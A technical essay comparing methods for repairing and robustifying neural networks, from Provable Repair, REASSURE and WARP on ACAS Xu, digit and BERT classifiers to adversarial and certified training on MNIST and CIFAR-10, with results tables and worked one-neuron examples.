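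The photographs are unaltered, but image classifiers often get them wrong. SqueezeNet, a classifier with 727,626 parameters, got 18.6% of them right, compared with 93.6% of ordinary photographs from the same nine classes. Provable Repair corrected all 752 photographs by changing any one of seven layers. For two other layers the solver proved that no repair existed, and for one it ran out of time. The photographs have no common feature, so there was no sensible test set for measuring generalisation.

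The lower drawdown is a real advantage, but the comparison slightly favors Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. They chose the layer with the lowest drawdown using the same 500 or so pictures on which they report it. Repairing every layer to find the best one took over four hours in sequence, or about an hour and a half in parallel, so the 8 minutes in the table understates the total time.

A milder form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early, caused no drawdown but repaired very little, getting at most 28% of the repair pictures right.

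### From a clean digit to a foggy one

The second task used a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters. It was 96.5% accurate on clean digits but only 19.5% accurate on digits with artificial fog. Each repair covered a line of images

I + t · (F − I), with t from 0 to 1,

where I is a clean digit and F is the same digit in fog. The class had to stay the same along the whole line.

This is a proximity property, but it is much easier to interpret than one defined by a pixel radius. The points between I and F look roughly like the digit in thinner fog, so they resemble images that could occur. Fog doesn't turn a 7 into a 5, so the correct label is clear. Other foggy digits are an obvious test of whether the repair generalises.

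The 100 lines had 16,024 corners, so each line crossed about 80 linear regions on average. Provable Repair made the classifier correct at every point on every line. Fine-tuning used 16,024 points chosen at random from the lines and guaranteed nothing about the other points on them.

Fine-tuning often did better than Provable Repair on foggy digits outside the repair set. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that it sometimes generalised slightly better, with higher drawdown, but this understates their results. With the lower learning rate and at least 25 lines, fine-tuning beat the layer 3 repair on both measures, and it generalised 15 to 18 points better than the layer 2 repair with about one or two points more drawdown. Provable Repair did better with only 10 lines, where the layer 2 repair had a drawdown of 1.3 points and fine-tuning at least 8.3.

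Fine-tuning was also very sensitive to its settings. With the higher learning rate and 50 lines, it got stuck and left the classifier at roughly chance accuracy. The linear program has no learning rate, but the engineer still has to choose which layer to repair.

The guarantee covers only the 100 lines. A different pattern of fog on one of the digits used in the repair would fall outside that digit's line. Accuracy on foggy digits in general rose from 19.5% to 62.4% after the layer 2 repair, so the classifier still misclassified more than a third of them.

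### Slices of an ACAS Xu rule

The third task used φ8, one of the ACAS Xu properties on which SpecRepair had failed. φ8 covers a five-dimensional set, but the method for finding linear regions works only in one or two dimensions on networks of this size, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the network on ten flat slices that contained violations.

φ8 also allows either of two advisories, and a linear program can't express "either". At each corner they required whichever of the two the original network had scored higher. Any network that obeys this stricter rule also obeys φ8 on the slices.

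Only the last layer could be repaired. The repaired network satisfied φ8 everywhere on the ten slices. On other slices, it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples and made no errors on 5,466 inputs that the original network had got right. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more counterexamples, but the fine-tuned network got 650 of those previously correct inputs wrong. It also got 181 of its own training points wrong, compared with three for the original network.

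The repaired network still violates φ8, since 290 counterexamples remained. Repairing ten planes can't prove the whole property, because planes have no volume in a five-dimensional set. Fine-tuning only one of the last two layers also corrected all 5,466 of the other counterexamples, in under three seconds and with a drawdown below 1%. But it left between 10 and 50 errors among the training points, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who needs a guarantee.

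### REASSURE: a patch for each faulty region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region. The patch has two parts. One is an affine function p(x), the correction needed inside the region, which a linear program makes as small as possible. The other is a support network g(x), which is 1 inside the region and quickly falls to 0 outside it. They combine as

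ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K),

where K is at least as large as p can ever be in size. Inside the region g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the expression equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs receive a number that is zero or negative, so the patch adds nothing.

In the toy network, the patch for the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8 could be p(x) = x − 0.5, which raises the output at 0.8 from −0.2 to 0.1. There is no jump, but the patch has to fade out beyond 0.8. If it does so within a distance of 0.01, the output falls from 0.1 at x = 0.8 to −0.24 at x = 0.81, an average slope of 34, compared with 4 in the original network. Fu and Li's guarantee that a patch won't break neighbouring regions holds only if the patch fades fast enough, which can conflict with a limit on slope.

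They compared REASSURE with Provable Repair on a HorizontalCAS network with three inputs. The network must advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, but it broke this rule in 87 linear regions. To check for side effects, they used 79 regions where the network correctly followed the mirror-image rule. The original network was 97.9% accurate. The table shows how many of the 79 regions each method broke and the network's accuracy after repair.

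| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE | Provable Repair, first layer | Provable Repair, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0%, 98.1% | 4%, 89.6% | 16%, 71.4% |
| 20 | 0%, 98.1% | 8%, 83.1% | 66%, 70.5% |
| 50 | 0%, 98.1% | 8%, 83.8% | 66%, 70.5% |
| 87 | 0%, 97.8% | 0%, 85.6% | 66%, 70.5% |

Both methods repaired every region they were given. REASSURE clearly did less damage, and it took about 2.5 seconds for all 87 regions, compared with 26 for Provable Repair. The mirror-image test misses a lot of the damage. In the bottom row, changing the first layer to repair all 87 regions broke none of the 79 correct ones, but overall accuracy still fell by 12 points.

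Such a local repair hardly generalises. In another experiment, Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on images it had misclassified in its 10,000-image test set. Accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 98.1% after 10 repairs, 98.2% after 20, 98.5% after 50 and 99.0% after 100. The repaired images alone would account for each increase, so the patches did no visible harm but don't seem to have corrected other misclassified digits either.

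Each patch also makes the network larger. On HorizontalCAS, a patch added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000. On AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, patches attached to an inner layer added 500,000 on average. Patches attached to the input would have added about a thousand times as many.

Tao and Thakur report in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* that later work showed REASSURE to be unsound and incomplete, despite its title. It can return a network that still breaks the rule, and it can fail to find a repair that exists. PatchPro, a later method, attaches patches to whole violated neighbourhoods instead of single linear regions.

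### Too many corners

A line segment has two corners, a rectangle has four and an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ. For a local robustness property on a digit image with 784 pixels, the box has about 10²³⁶ corners. Provable Repair also needs the corners of every linear region inside the box, and the expected number of regions grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m neurons and n inputs.

REASSURE uses the sides of a region instead of listing its corners. A box with 784 inputs has only 1,568 sides, each described by one inequality. If a linear function stays below some limit throughout the box, adding up suitable multiples of those inequalities proves it. The linear program can therefore search for the patch and the proof together. But REASSURE still has to treat each faulty region separately.

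Tao and colleagues' method, APRNN, changes the weights of one layer and the constants in that layer and all later ones, so the problem has no products of unknowns. It needs neither a second copy of the network nor a list of linear regions. Extra constraints fix which neurons are on at each corner of the input set. If every corner has the same pattern, the whole set lies within one linear region of the repaired network, and checking the corners is enough.

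The repaired network has the same structure as the original and no jumps, but keeping these properties can require a larger change. In the toy network, the smallest change that puts 0 and 0.8 in the same region moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. This moves the class boundary from 0.75 to 1.05, whereas the Provable Repair solution moves it to 0.825. APRNN works on much larger image classifiers, such as VGG19 and ResNet152, but it still needs the corners of the input set itself, so it cannot handle a pixel-radius box.

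PREPARED, the method in Tao and Thakur's study, replaces the corners with bounds, much as a verifier does, but with the weights unknown. If an input x lies between a and b, then w·x can't exceed the larger of w·a and w·b. The linear program introduces a variable v for the upper bound and requires v ≥ w·a and v ≥ w·b, which are both linear in the unknown weight w. The number of inequalities grows with the number of weights instead of doubling with every input. PREPARED changes the weights only in the first layer it edits and changes only the constants in later layers, to avoid products of unknowns.

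PREPARED repaired the network in all 423 problems where it broke a property from the 2022 verification competition, each within 45 seconds. A method that combined APRNN with fine-tuning and a verifier repaired 117 of them within ten minutes each. Tao and Thakur built that combination themselves because no efficient competitor existed. PREPARED bounds each neuron's range separately, so it probably changes some weights more than necessary.

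Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of editing to rules about a network's gradients, which is closer to repairing smoothness. They tested it on image classifiers and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

### WARP: repairing text classifiers

Exact repair is harder for transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because they contain many operations that aren't piecewise linear. Nawas, Tao and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* guarantees correct answers on a chosen set of images without changing the network's structure. *RepTran* (2026) searches for better weights without offering guarantees. On 18 sets of faults in image transformers, it broke fewer than 5.7% of previously correct answers.

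Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair text classifiers in *WARP*. They argue that earlier transformer repair methods with guarantees could adjust too few weights because they changed only the final layer. In a classifier with two classes and 768 internal values, that layer has 1,536 weights. WARP changes the layer before it, which has 589,824 weights, although by default it restricts the change to two directions to save computation.

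All earlier layers stay fixed, so each sentence always reaches this layer as the same vector v of 768 numbers, its internal representation. The method works with the gap, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. It repeats three steps:

1. Use the slope of the gap at the current weights to estimate how a small weight change would affect it.
2. Solve a quadratic program for a small weight change that brings the estimated gap to at least 1 for every sentence being repaired, and keeps it at 0.3 or more for a set of sentences that the classifier already gets right.
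3. Apply the change and calculate the true gaps. Stop if every repaired sentence has reached 1.

The main experiments took four to six rounds. The true gap can differ from the estimate, so the guarantee for repaired sentences comes from the final check.

Each repaired sentence then gets a certified radius,

ε* = gap / (2L), with L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖.

Here W and W_c are the weights of the repaired layer and the final layer, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the last two layers. As with a single score, dividing the margin by L gives a safe distance. The factor of 2 accounts for the correct class's score falling while another rises.

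Hsu and colleagues tested BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on two tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a text as positive or negative, and in RTE, it determines whether one sentence follows from another. The repairs used between 47 and 108 sentences altered to fool a classifier. The table shows accuracy on other altered sentences, then on ordinary text.

| Task and model | Original | One-layer fine-tuning (LoRA) | Full fine-tuning | WARP |
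|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 22.3%, 98.2% | 56.7%, 97.5% | 50.2%, 93.6% | 69.0%, 91.4% |
| SST-2, BERT | 23.2%, 98.5% | 60.0%, 98.0% | 56.7%, 93.8% | 64.7%, 92.7% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 37.4%, 99.2% | 32.3%, 97.0% | 36.3%, 80.8% | 44.1%, 83.8% |
| RTE, BERT | 39.3%, 99.0% | 40.6%, 99.0% | 40.1%, 87.4% | 47.9%, 86.2% |

WARP and full fine-tuning corrected every sentence in the repair set, while LoRA corrected between 45.5% and 91.9%. WARP also generalised best in all four cases. But its drawdown was 6 to 7 points on SST-2 and 13 to 15 on RTE. It also still classified less than half of the altered RTE sentences correctly, even though the task has only two possible answers.

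The set of sentences to preserve was crucial. Without it, DistilBERT's accuracy on new altered sentences rose to 79.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary SST-2 text fell to 0.8%. In a task with two classes, 0.8% accuracy means that the classifier reversed nearly all its answers. Just before the repair, it had been wrong on 79.1% of the altered sentences, so reversing every answer would have given almost the same accuracy on them as the repair did. Like the driving model that learned to brake indiscriminately, the classifier had learned a crude rule whose failure shows up only in tests on ordinary inputs.

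With 2,400 preserved sentences instead of the usual 800, WARP's accuracy was 95.8% on ordinary text and 64.3% on altered sentences. That was 1.7 points lower than LoRA on ordinary text but 7.6 points higher on altered sentences, a much better tradeoff than with 800.

### Representations without sentences

WARP certifies a ball around a representation, but many of the points inside may correspond to no sentence. The verification competition's boxes around rewritten sentences have the same problem. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap and write that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

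Hsu and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the problem is serious for WARP. The median certified radius on SST-2 was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT, whose repaired layer can stretch vectors much more. In DistilBERT, the median distance from 1,207 new altered sentences to the nearest repaired representation was 36.9 times the certified radius, and only five sentences were within 20 times that radius. The certificates therefore give almost no guarantee about the altered sentences that the classifier is likely to meet.

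The repair still helped nearby sentences more than distant ones. Accuracy was 87.8% for sentences at 20 to 25 times the radius and 46.8% for those beyond 50 times. This is evidence that the repair generalises, but it comes from testing rather than formal proof.

Hsu and colleagues reply that the radius is very conservative. When they moved repaired representations in random directions, the class typically didn't change until the distance reached about 25 times the certified radius in DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times in BERT. They suggest that a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant would enlarge the certificates.

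That would help, but probably not enough. Random movements can miss the nearest point where the class changes, so the true safe distance is at most the distance measured this way and may be much shorter. In DistilBERT, only 54 of the 1,207 sentences were within 25 times the radius, so even a perfect certificate would leave out most of the sentences. In BERT, every altered sentence was beyond the distance at which random movements first changed a class.

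Casadio and colleagues draw a box around rewordings of a sentence instead of enlarging the ball. The competition used such boxes too, but Casadio and colleagues rotate theirs to fit the rewordings more closely. They also measure how many new rewordings fall inside the verified regions. In their experiments, the rotated boxes were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new sentences with the same meaning. The benefit came partly from a better size and partly from the shape. Training on these regions also worked better than training on balls or adding more examples.

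The fog lines also connect inputs that people know should get the same answer. With text, however, a rewording can change the meaning. Casadio and colleagues consider a classifier that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A language model reworded one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about that. If the region includes this sentence, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. They therefore recommend reporting how often sentences with a different meaning fall inside the verified regions, alongside the share of regions that the verifier proves.

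## MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers: training on proximity violations

WARP and the other repair methods start with a trained network and a limited list of violations. Researchers more often address proximity violations during training. The most widely used way to improve a model with proximity violations is adversarial training. Throughout training, it searches for a violation near each training image and updates the network on any it finds. Much of the research uses the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, which both have ten classes.

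### One training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with no entry larger than ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is an image with correct label y, and L is the training loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted change δ to the pixels. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y) instead.

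Finding the exact maximum is as hard as verification, so adversarial training uses a falsifier. The usual choice, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the permitted box and repeats the step

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L)).

The gradient ∇L shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises it, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from the original. After about ten steps, the program updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the altered image:

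θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ, x′, y),

where η is the learning rate and the gradient is now with respect to the weights. The program then discards x′. The ACAS Xu repair loop keeps every counterexample on a list, whereas adversarial training searches again each time an image comes up, because the network has changed.

For example, the one-neuron network g(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) should stay positive for x from 0 to 0.8. If the search starts at 0.55 with α = 0.1, it moves to 0.65, 0.75 and then 0.8, where the output is −0.2. If it starts below 0.5, the neuron is off and the gradient is zero, so the search never moves. On average, five out of eight random starts would therefore miss the violation.

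Suppose the search reaches 0.8, and the update changes each of the network's three numbers by 0.02 times the output's sensitivity to it. The constant rises from 1 to 1.02, the slope falls from 4 to 3.994 and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.58. The output at 0.8 becomes about 0.14, which removes the violation. The threshold changed most only because the output is most sensitive to it. The update would be the same if the real fault were in the slope, the training data or the choice of ε.

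Adversarial training changes the whole model in this way without determining which weights caused a violation, whether the altered image could occur, or what the violations have in common. The TaxiNet team could describe its failures before retraining, but nobody describes the violations used in adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the main public leaderboard trained on 500 million samples, far too many for anyone to look at.

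### Replacing the attack with a bound

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, since it may miss a worse input. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε. To find the upper limit of each weighted sum in the next layer, it takes the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights. For the lower limit, it does the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and the calculation continues layer by layer.

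The method trains the network to minimise a loss calculated from the lowest possible output score for the correct class and the highest possible output scores for all the others. If the correct class still scores highest with these values, this proves that the network is locally robust for that image.

These are the same crude bounds that put the maximum of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) at 2 when it is 1. The training loss can therefore penalise a violation that doesn't exist, and the network has to become simple enough for crude bounds to work on it. Verifiers compute much tighter bounds, but training with those bounds usually gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to the loss becoming discontinuous and harder to minimise.

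Most recent methods combine the two losses, for example as

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds),

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. Melis and colleagues replace the first part with a comparison to a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose outputs the new network learns to match on attacked images. On one dataset they tried values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering α raised ordinary accuracy throughout. It also raised the share of images with a proof at first, but below a certain point that share fell sharply.

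Certified training is no better at diagnosis. It doesn't even produce a specific violation, only a limit on how bad one could be.

### Measuring the effect with a verifier

An adversarially trained network may resist an attack because its violations have moved further away, or because they are still close by but harder for that attack to find. Many proposed defences turned out to have only hidden their violations. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier to find out which explanation was correct for a small digit classifier.

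The network had three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights. It was trained once normally, reaching 97% accuracy, and once adversarially. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong classes, a search looked for the smallest change to the image that would produce that class, making 90 searches per network. Each search started with a violation found by a strong attack and used its distance from the image as the upper limit. The verifier Reluplex then checked whether a violation existed within a smaller distance. If one did, the search reduced the upper limit, and if not, it raised the lower limit. This continued until the two limits were less than 0.001 apart.

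The verifier finished 38 searches on the normal network and 81 on the adversarially trained one; 35 searches finished on both. In those 35, the average distance to the nearest violation rose by a factor of 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 to 42 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. The verifier ruled out any closer violation for those images and classes, so no future attack can find one.

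The factor of 4.2 may be somewhat high for the images as a whole, because the searches that finished on the normal network were mostly those with a violation close by. Over all 90 searches, the average distance rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. This average uses the closest violation found whenever the verifier ran out of time. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since all the searches come from ten images.

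In 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest violation was closer after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average. Adversarial training minimises an average loss, so it can make the classifier less robust on some images while improving it on others. An engineer who needed to remove a particular violation would have to check it separately.

Carlini and colleagues also found that, for both networks, the attack's violations were on average about 12% further away than the true nearest ones. If adversarial training had only hidden violations from the attack, this gap should have grown. The similar gap is good evidence that adversarial training really moves violations, at least in a network this small.

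### Robust and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

For larger networks, researchers usually report robust accuracy and certified accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the image makes the network misclassify it.

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04% robust accuracy. The best entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*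 (2026).

These figures can only fall, because a stronger attack may find violations that the standard ones missed. A modified version of the leading network scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, but 73.10% under attacks adapted to it.

Certified accuracy is much lower. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with networks of the same design that learned from them through certified training. The verifier checked the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes for each.

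| Radius ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained networks resist more attacks but are almost impossible to verify. A certified accuracy of 0.0% means that the verifier ran out of time on the 41.6% of images where the attacks failed, not that every image has a violation nearby. Certified training closes most of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by 7 points at the smaller radius and 23 at the larger one.

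In June 2026, Melis and colleagues reported the highest certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, 65.08% at a radius of 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. A network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 does better at the larger radius, with 40.39%. MNIST digits are far easier to certify, and Melis and colleagues certified 98.5% of images at ε = 0.1 and 94.0% at ε = 0.3, where 1 is the full brightness range.

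Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In the same comparison, plain interval training, a 2018 method, reaches 35.28% with careful tuning, about half a point less than the newest method. At 2/255, the newest method is 9 points ahead. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They also found that recent advances were much smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii, and that many published results came from poorly tuned versions.

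How much ordinary accuracy robust models lose depends heavily on which ordinary model they are compared with. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. On average, they were 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust were 5.85 points below the best ordinary model.

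The same-design comparison better isolates the effect of training, but Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the models because no figure for the exact one was available. The average also includes many older models. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. An ordinary network with the same resources would probably do better too.

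### Robustness that doesn't carry over to new images

Adversarial training removes violations around the training images, but an engineer also needs the classifier to be more robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training reduces robustness on new images.

In one experiment, a CIFAR-10 network was trained for 200 passes through the data and attacked with PGD at ε = 8/255 during training. Shortly after the 100th pass, when the learning rate dropped, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end it misclassified 51.4%, although its loss on attacked training images had kept falling. Over that period, the network became more robust around the images it trained on but less robust around others.

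Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It also appeared on images of house numbers, where the error rose from 39.0% to 45.6%, and on ImageNet photographs, where it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. When training continues like this, ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get much worse.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. With early stopping, Mądry and colleagues' original method had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a later method that researchers had considered a substantial advance. When training continued to the end, TRADES's error rose to 50.6%. Much of the field's apparent progress had therefore come from early stopping. Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop, so the early-stopping figures are slightly optimistic.

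They also tried penalizing large weights and training on images that had patches removed or were blended with other images. None of these worked better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images did sometimes give a more robust network, but results varied a lot from one training pass to the next. *On robust overfitting* (2023) cites other remedies, including learned smoothing and activation functions with low curvature.

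More data has since become the main remedy. Most of the top ten networks on RobustBench trained on tens or hundreds of millions of artificial images from generative models. In most of Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, the network trained on each artificial image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise where the violations around that image are. One network trained entirely on artificial images reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Better artificial images and a better balance between network size and amount of data also helped.

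The ten-step search makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. From hundreds of training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They also estimated that accuracy on these images would level off at around 90%, however much computing power is available.

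When Carlini and colleagues reported no overfitting, they meant overfitting to a particular attack. Using a verifier, they showed that violations had moved farther from ten images, a result that holds for any attack. Rice and colleagues found that violations move away much less from images the network hasn't seen.

### Digits that become other digits

In all these results, every removed violation counts as an improvement. This is correct only if the true class stays the same throughout the permitted neighbourhood. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

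Researchers often used radii of 0.3 or 0.4 for MNIST, which allow large changes. At ε = 0.5, every pixel could become the same mid-grey, so any digit could turn into the same blank image, and a classifier could be robust everywhere only by giving every digit the same class. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within radii of 0.3 and 0.4 that would make people see a different digit. Their program took a test image, searched the dataset for the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

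Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed in with ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| Radius ε | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers tested another team's network on these images. That team had used certified training to prove an accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images made by a program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

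The proof correctly showed that the network gave the same answer throughout those neighbourhoods, but the property requiring this was wrong. If the network had recognised the new digit, a verifier would have reported a counterexample, and training would then have removed the correct answer.

Adversarial training made the network agree with people less often on the program's successful alterations. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on only 33% of these images, and a network adversarially trained for that radius agreed on none. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this drop, because it is computed with the original labels, so unchanged answers count as correct.

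### Photographs that people also misclassify

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about a tenth of the larger radii used for MNIST digits, so perturbations should change the true class less often. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the unaltered ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

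If people labelled all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, as the network did, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This implies that they labelled about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. The attack lowered their accuracy on these images by about 25 points, but they also mislabelled roughly one in nine of the unaltered versions. Nearly a third of people's errors on the attacked images might therefore come from photographs that were already hard to recognise before the attack.

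The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image stayed valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one who was confident, gave the original label. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most labellers agreed with the network rather than the original label. The attack had apparently turned these images into recognisable objects of another class, so the network's answer was probably right, and training it to give the original label would make it worse.

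Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so most of the network's errors are real. The study had only three participants, all from the team that built the network, which is too few to give a precise human limit. Their 90% could match the 90% ceiling in the computing estimate by chance, so the match does not confirm that ceiling.

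The study also covered only images on which the attack had succeeded. If an attack changed an image's true class but the network kept its old answer, the image counted as one of the network's 7,371 successes and nobody examined it. Tramèr and colleagues found such cases among the digits, so the number of invalid images could be higher than 727.

### Whether a smaller radius solves the problem

The natural response is to choose a radius too small to change the true class. If the true boundary in the one-neuron example is at 0.75, cutting ε from 0.4 to 0.3 removes the violation without changing the network.

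A small radius largely avoids the problem of incorrect properties. Changing pixel brightness by two steps out of 255 will hardly ever turn an image of a cat into one of a dog, so nearly every violation at 2/255 is a real error. A smaller radius also reduces ordinary accuracy much less, as in De Palma's comparison.

But a small radius leaves most of the original problem unsolved, because the network can still make obvious mistakes just outside it, such as on a photograph that is slightly darker all over. A single radius also can't suit every image. The input 0.7 in the example is only 0.05 from the boundary, and a radius small enough for the image closest to a boundary is needlessly small for the rest. Setting a radius for each image would require knowing where the true class changes, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn.

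Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this. If a distance measure put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, we could classify images perfectly by keeping one example of each class and assigning each image to the class of the nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

Their experiments also suggest that small radii still do some harm. They trained digit classifiers at a range of radii and tested them on the altered digits. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network. A network trained at 0.2 also did worse than the undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Training for a small neighbourhood had made the networks less responsive outside it too, where the true class does change.

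The objection is valid, but it comes from digits altered specifically to change their class, which may be rare in ordinary use. Neither study ran the same test on photographs at a radius as small as 2/255. On present evidence, the property is true at a small radius, but enforcing it could still do harm.

Tramèr and colleagues had some success with another approach, adding small rotations and shifts to the attack during training. This teaches the network about changes that preserve a digit's class and makes robustness at unreasonably large radii harder to achieve. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

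## PatchPro: a separate patch for each violated neighbourhood

Adversarial training removes violations by changing weights that affect every image. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a method that leaves the trained network unchanged. PatchPro starts with a list of local robustness violations and adds a small extra network, called a patch, for each neighbourhood that contains a violation. REASSURE also adds patches, but each one covers a single linear region, and the neighbourhood of an image can contain far too many regions to repair one at a time.

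### Turning a verifier's bound into a patch

PatchPro needs the original images and the radius ε. For each new input, an indicator checks whether it lies within ε of a listed image, which only requires comparing pixel values. If the input lies in the neighbourhood of image i, the repaired network's output is

F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x),

where N is the original network and Pᵢ is the patch for that neighbourhood. In most of the experiments a patch is a single linear layer, so it changes each class's score by a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

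The patch learns from a verifier called DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by straight lines. For every wrong class k, DeepPoly finds an affine function that limits how far the score of k can exceed the score of the correct class c:

F(x)ₖ − F(x)_c ≤ αₖ · x + βₖ for every x in the neighbourhood.

The largest value of the right-hand side is easy to find, because each pixel can be set to whichever end of its range makes the sum larger. The loss is the sum of these largest values over the wrong classes, with negative values counted as zero. When the loss reaches zero, no wrong class can score higher than the correct one anywhere in the neighbourhood, so the property holds, apart from a possible tie.

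The counterexample itself plays no part in this training. It only shows that the neighbourhood needs a repair.

Certified training also minimises a loss calculated from bounds, but it has to find one set of weights that works for every image, which is much harder than finding a patch that works in one neighbourhood. An earlier repair method, ART, trains the whole network on such a loss, and in Chi and colleagues' tests it reduced the accuracy of MNIST classifiers to roughly that of guessing.

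For example, the one-neuron network g(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) should stay positive for x from 0 to 0.8. On that interval ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.375x, so g is at least 1 − 1.5x. This lower bound is −0.2 at x = 0.8, which makes the loss 0.2. The patch adds ax + b to the output, with a and b starting at zero. At x = 0.8, the loss falls by 0.8 per unit increase in a and by 1 per unit increase in b, so one gradient step of size 0.125 gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.125. The lower bound becomes 1.125 − 1.4x, which is at least 0.005 on the whole interval, so the patched network is proved positive there.

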